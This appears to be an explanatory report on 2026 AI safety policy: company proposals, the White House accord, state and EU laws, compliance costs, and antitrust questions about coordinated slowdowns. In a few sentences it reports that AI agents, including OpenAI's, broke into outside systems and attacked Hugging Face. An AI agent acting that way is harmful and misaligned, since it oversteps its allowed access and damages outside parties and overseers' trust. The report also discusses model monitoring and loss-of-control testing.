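Until June 2026, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that require AI companies to publish information. That month, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises the detailed proposal that Anthropic published with the essay. Outside experts would have to test the most capable models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could block a model that failed. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

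OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), released the same month, proposed a national framework modelled on existing state laws and a stronger role for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. In August, according to Fortune (2026), the company asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state AI safety law that OpenAI had originally opposed.

On 9 September OpenAI went further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reports, but only for the "handful" of laboratories building the most capable systems. He also endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*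 (2026) connects the call to incidents that summer in which AI agents, including OpenAI's own, broke into outside systems.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" three days later. He wanted AI companies to slow down without stopping, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

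1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the first step. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" but made no specific commitment, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

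### What they had got by December

The first step progressed the most. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture within a week and discussed a pilot with the outside evaluator METR. But after Amodei's second essay on pacing, thezvi concluded that evaluators were not getting the full employee-like access the companies had promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

The second step produced a voluntary White House accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It covers what President Trump calls "super intelligence", a term that here refers to AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four requirements: a company must monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring,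 hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. None of the four limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn them into law later. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, still considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation.

The third step achieved little. Six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Paris call" that autumn, promising some independent testing and early warnings. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

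Congress had not passed a binding national law by 2 December, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The leading House proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would make developers publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

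The bill's original text would have replaced some state AI laws for three years. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control the House from January, but Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* notes that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill.

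### The rules that already exist

Without a federal law, the main binding rules come from American states and the European Union.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations with over $500 million in revenue | Thresholds aligned with California's | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above about 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
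| What they must do | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the largest models, also test for and reduce severe risks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
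| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Illinois has a similar transparency law, SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. In *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, lockestep1776 observes that a developer subject to both California and New York law will in practice work to the 72-hour deadline. New York has therefore shortened the deadline for companies based in California.

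The American fines are tiny for the companies they target. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue, while the European maximum is 3%, or $1.5 billion. If complying with a duty costs $10 million, paying an occasional American fine could be cheaper. Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter these companies more than the fines do.

The EU uses no revenue threshold, so its stricter duties can apply to a start-up, or to a Chinese laboratory with few European sales, if its model is large enough. The same company might have almost no duties in California.

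### What a revenue threshold does to the cost

The cost estimates at the start of this report, from a few hundred hours of work to €400,000 per system, mostly concern other rules. Anthropic's planned spending gives some idea of what thorough outside evaluation could cost. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, in building the capacity for such evaluation. No American law requires anything this expensive. That annual amount is less than half a percent of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 pace, but it would be 40% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year.

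If complying with a law costs every covered company $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The smaller company pays a hundred times as much per dollar of sales.

A $500 million revenue threshold exempts smaller companies, but a company that crosses it must pay the full cost of compliance at once. A company with a 20% profit margin earns $100 million at the threshold, or $90 million after paying $10 million for compliance. Its revenue has to reach $550 million before it earns $100 million again. That could discourage a company whose sales have levelled off from growing past the threshold, but a fast-growing AI company would pass through this range in a few months.

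The FRONTIER Act would add a second tier of requirements for very large developers, according to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. All large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past three years would also have to pay a licensed organisation to keep assessing whether the framework is good enough. For a company that size, a requirement costing $10 million would take less than 0.2% of revenue.

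Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. He may be right about laws on chatbots or age checks, which apply to many companies. His argument is weaker against the frontier laws because they exempt small businesses from their main duties.

### A way to stop penalising care

Leading AI companies may sincerely want binding rules because acting alone puts them at a disadvantage. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a rule for all three labs would. The restrained lab also gives up its chance of winning to rivals that carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026, and their competitors kept launching models. A law could protect a careful company from that loss, just as international limits on CFCs protected DuPont from foreign producers that could have gone on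 selling them.

A voluntary agreement leaves out whoever refuses to join, and in Polborn's model the most reckless developer determines the danger for everyone. Amodei argued similarly in September that regulating all leading American companies is the most effective way to slow down, because it reaches those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow detection of a rival's halt can also keep both firms going. Amodei's embedded evaluators would address this problem because an evaluator inside a company could report a halt much sooner than a rival could guess it.

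But this argument requires rules that reduce the pressure to hurry, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act would reduce it only slightly. They concentrate on plans, reports and audits, and set no general limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, labs that must do more safety work without such a limit offset part of the benefit by developing faster. The companies may regard these laws as a first step, and audits would make a later speed limit easier to enforce.

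### A way to keep competitors down

Critics can also argue that the companies have a financial motive. Suppose two leading developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with each other. If both agreed to cut this to $5 billion, each would save $5 billion and neither would lose customers to the other. They would want this agreement even if AI were harmless. Safety would be a respectable reason to give for it, and new rules could keep out competitors who might undermine it.

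The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Amodei's plan would lead to roughly that. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which enforces antitrust law, said that a company asking for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time sets off all his alarm bells, as quoted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion.

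The two developers in this example could save the money only if nobody else took their customers. Open-weight models are the most likely to do so. Many of them are Chinese, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* puts Chinese laboratories only months behind American companies. Lehane thinks most open models compete on cost and control, but he expects them to get steadily closer to today's best. A company whose lead is shrinking has a motive to slow the whole field, particularly if it is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was.

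### Coverage, opponents and other tests of motive

The companies asked for high thresholds, but they would have asked for low ones if they had wanted to burden small competitors. In an archived post in The Code, a writer speaking for Anthropic says that the company tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help smaller rivals, and that it objected to the lower threshold in an earlier California bill, SB 1047. The post overstates how much SB 53 exempts, since smaller developers of very large models must still publish basic information and report incidents. But the main costs fall on companies like Anthropic, which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, exempt newcomers gain because they can concentrate on performance.

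The post makes the same claim about slowing AI development. It says Anthropic would limit only the very best models and let others catch up. That would shrink the leaders' advantage, but a challenger that caught up would reach the same limit and find it hard to overtake them.

Opposition to binding rules doesn't divide neatly by company size. OpenAI did not welcome SB 53 at first, which suggests that the bill did not clearly favour the leading companies. Anthropic supported it but had been ambivalent about SB 1047. xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's broader AI law, which the state replaced in May with a much weaker one. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, attacked rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Yet Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so he seems to object more to who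 writes the rules than to having them.

OpenAI's change of mind fits both readings. It came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is a good reason to take the danger more seriously. But by then the rules would also have cost the company less. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that well-funded laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list.

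Amodei's position on liability and state law is better evidence, because adopting it would expose Anthropic to more risk. In his second essay on pacing, he said that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would have asked for the opposite on both points. OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act while the bill still overrode some state laws, although Lehane encouraged states to keep legislating until Congress acts.

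The capture argument is strongest where Amodei wants to restrict Chinese competitors. He supports tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against unauthorised distillation of leading models. These would raise costs for the laboratories that threaten Anthropic's lead. They would also make it easier for American companies to slow down without China overtaking them, which is the reason Amodei gives. Lehane, by contrast, wrote that safety rules shouldn't become a way to regulate open-weight models.

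### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to produce less is a classic example, because it lets all sellers charge more. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that an agreement to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output or innovation. A law on joint research gives such agreements only partial protection.

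Good intentions may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A 1969 suit accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, which shows why judges might be wary of rivals who agree on the pace of technology.

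Sharing information about threats carries much less legal risk. A 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department says that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks are unlikely to break antitrust law. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

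This difference explains part of the dispute over whether the companies need an exemption. Lehane said that OpenAI needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that those talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a general slowdown. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and his second step includes limits on speed. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

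Even companies that only want to share information face some uncertainty. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by summer 2026. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working together could draw the attention of antitrust regulators. New guidelines would help, but they would not stop a customer or competitor from suing.

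U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an antitrust exemption in July in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI, about cyber and biological threats, and about Chinese attempts to extract data from their models. A company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal, and the attorney general could still ask a court to stop the cooperation.

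The Senate bill is therefore mainly about information. A House amendment by Representative Latta of Ohio, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also protect exchanges whose only purpose is to coordinate strategies for reducing security risks through delay. That comes much closer to the slowdown Amodei wants, and also to the kind of agreement that Ferguson fears.

AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* lists only one action on the Senate bill, its introduction on 23 July. In September, a source told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, which would improve its chance of passing.

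Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the pace itself. Companies that slow down because a law requires it haven't made an agreement with each other, and American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for such a law.

### Who supplies the tests

AI companies influence the form of the rules, but none has the kind of control that SawStop's patents might have given SawStop, because none of the laws in the table requires a particular company's technique. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy two years before California required large developers to publish a safety framework. By then several of its rivals had similar documents, so it was hard to argue that writing one was impossible.

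SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and then holds the company to it. This keeps the leaders from imposing their standards on rivals, but it lets a careless company write a framework that requires little. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one version for the law and another "for real", and thinks xAI or Meta could probably game a required risk report without much difficulty.

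The FRONTIER Act would give outside assessors more power by letting them decide whether a very large developer's framework was adequate. According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, the Commerce Department would license competing assessors and could revoke their licences, and the law would not prescribe a single testing method. If only a few assessors qualified, a developer might wait months for an assessment while a competitor with an established assessor went ahead. The bill would require a government watchdog to study the market for assessors every year, partly to detect this problem.

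Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture could give it such a head start. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation capacity, which The American Conservative misreads as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion to evaluate it. Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for its work, as ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* confirms, so Accenture depends for income on the company it evaluates. Anthropic says it would prefer government or pooled funding in the long run. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture may also work for Anthropic's competitors.

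The same article suggests that METR isn't independent of Anthropic either, because of links through a donor. METR's behaviour does little to support this. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the threshold for automated research, and it would use its own money for the pilot the two are discussing.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. For now, this scale is an AI company's best chance to shape how others judge its rivals. It is voluntary, but if Commerce or its licensed assessors adopted it, companies that had no part in writing it would have to accept its definition of a serious failure.
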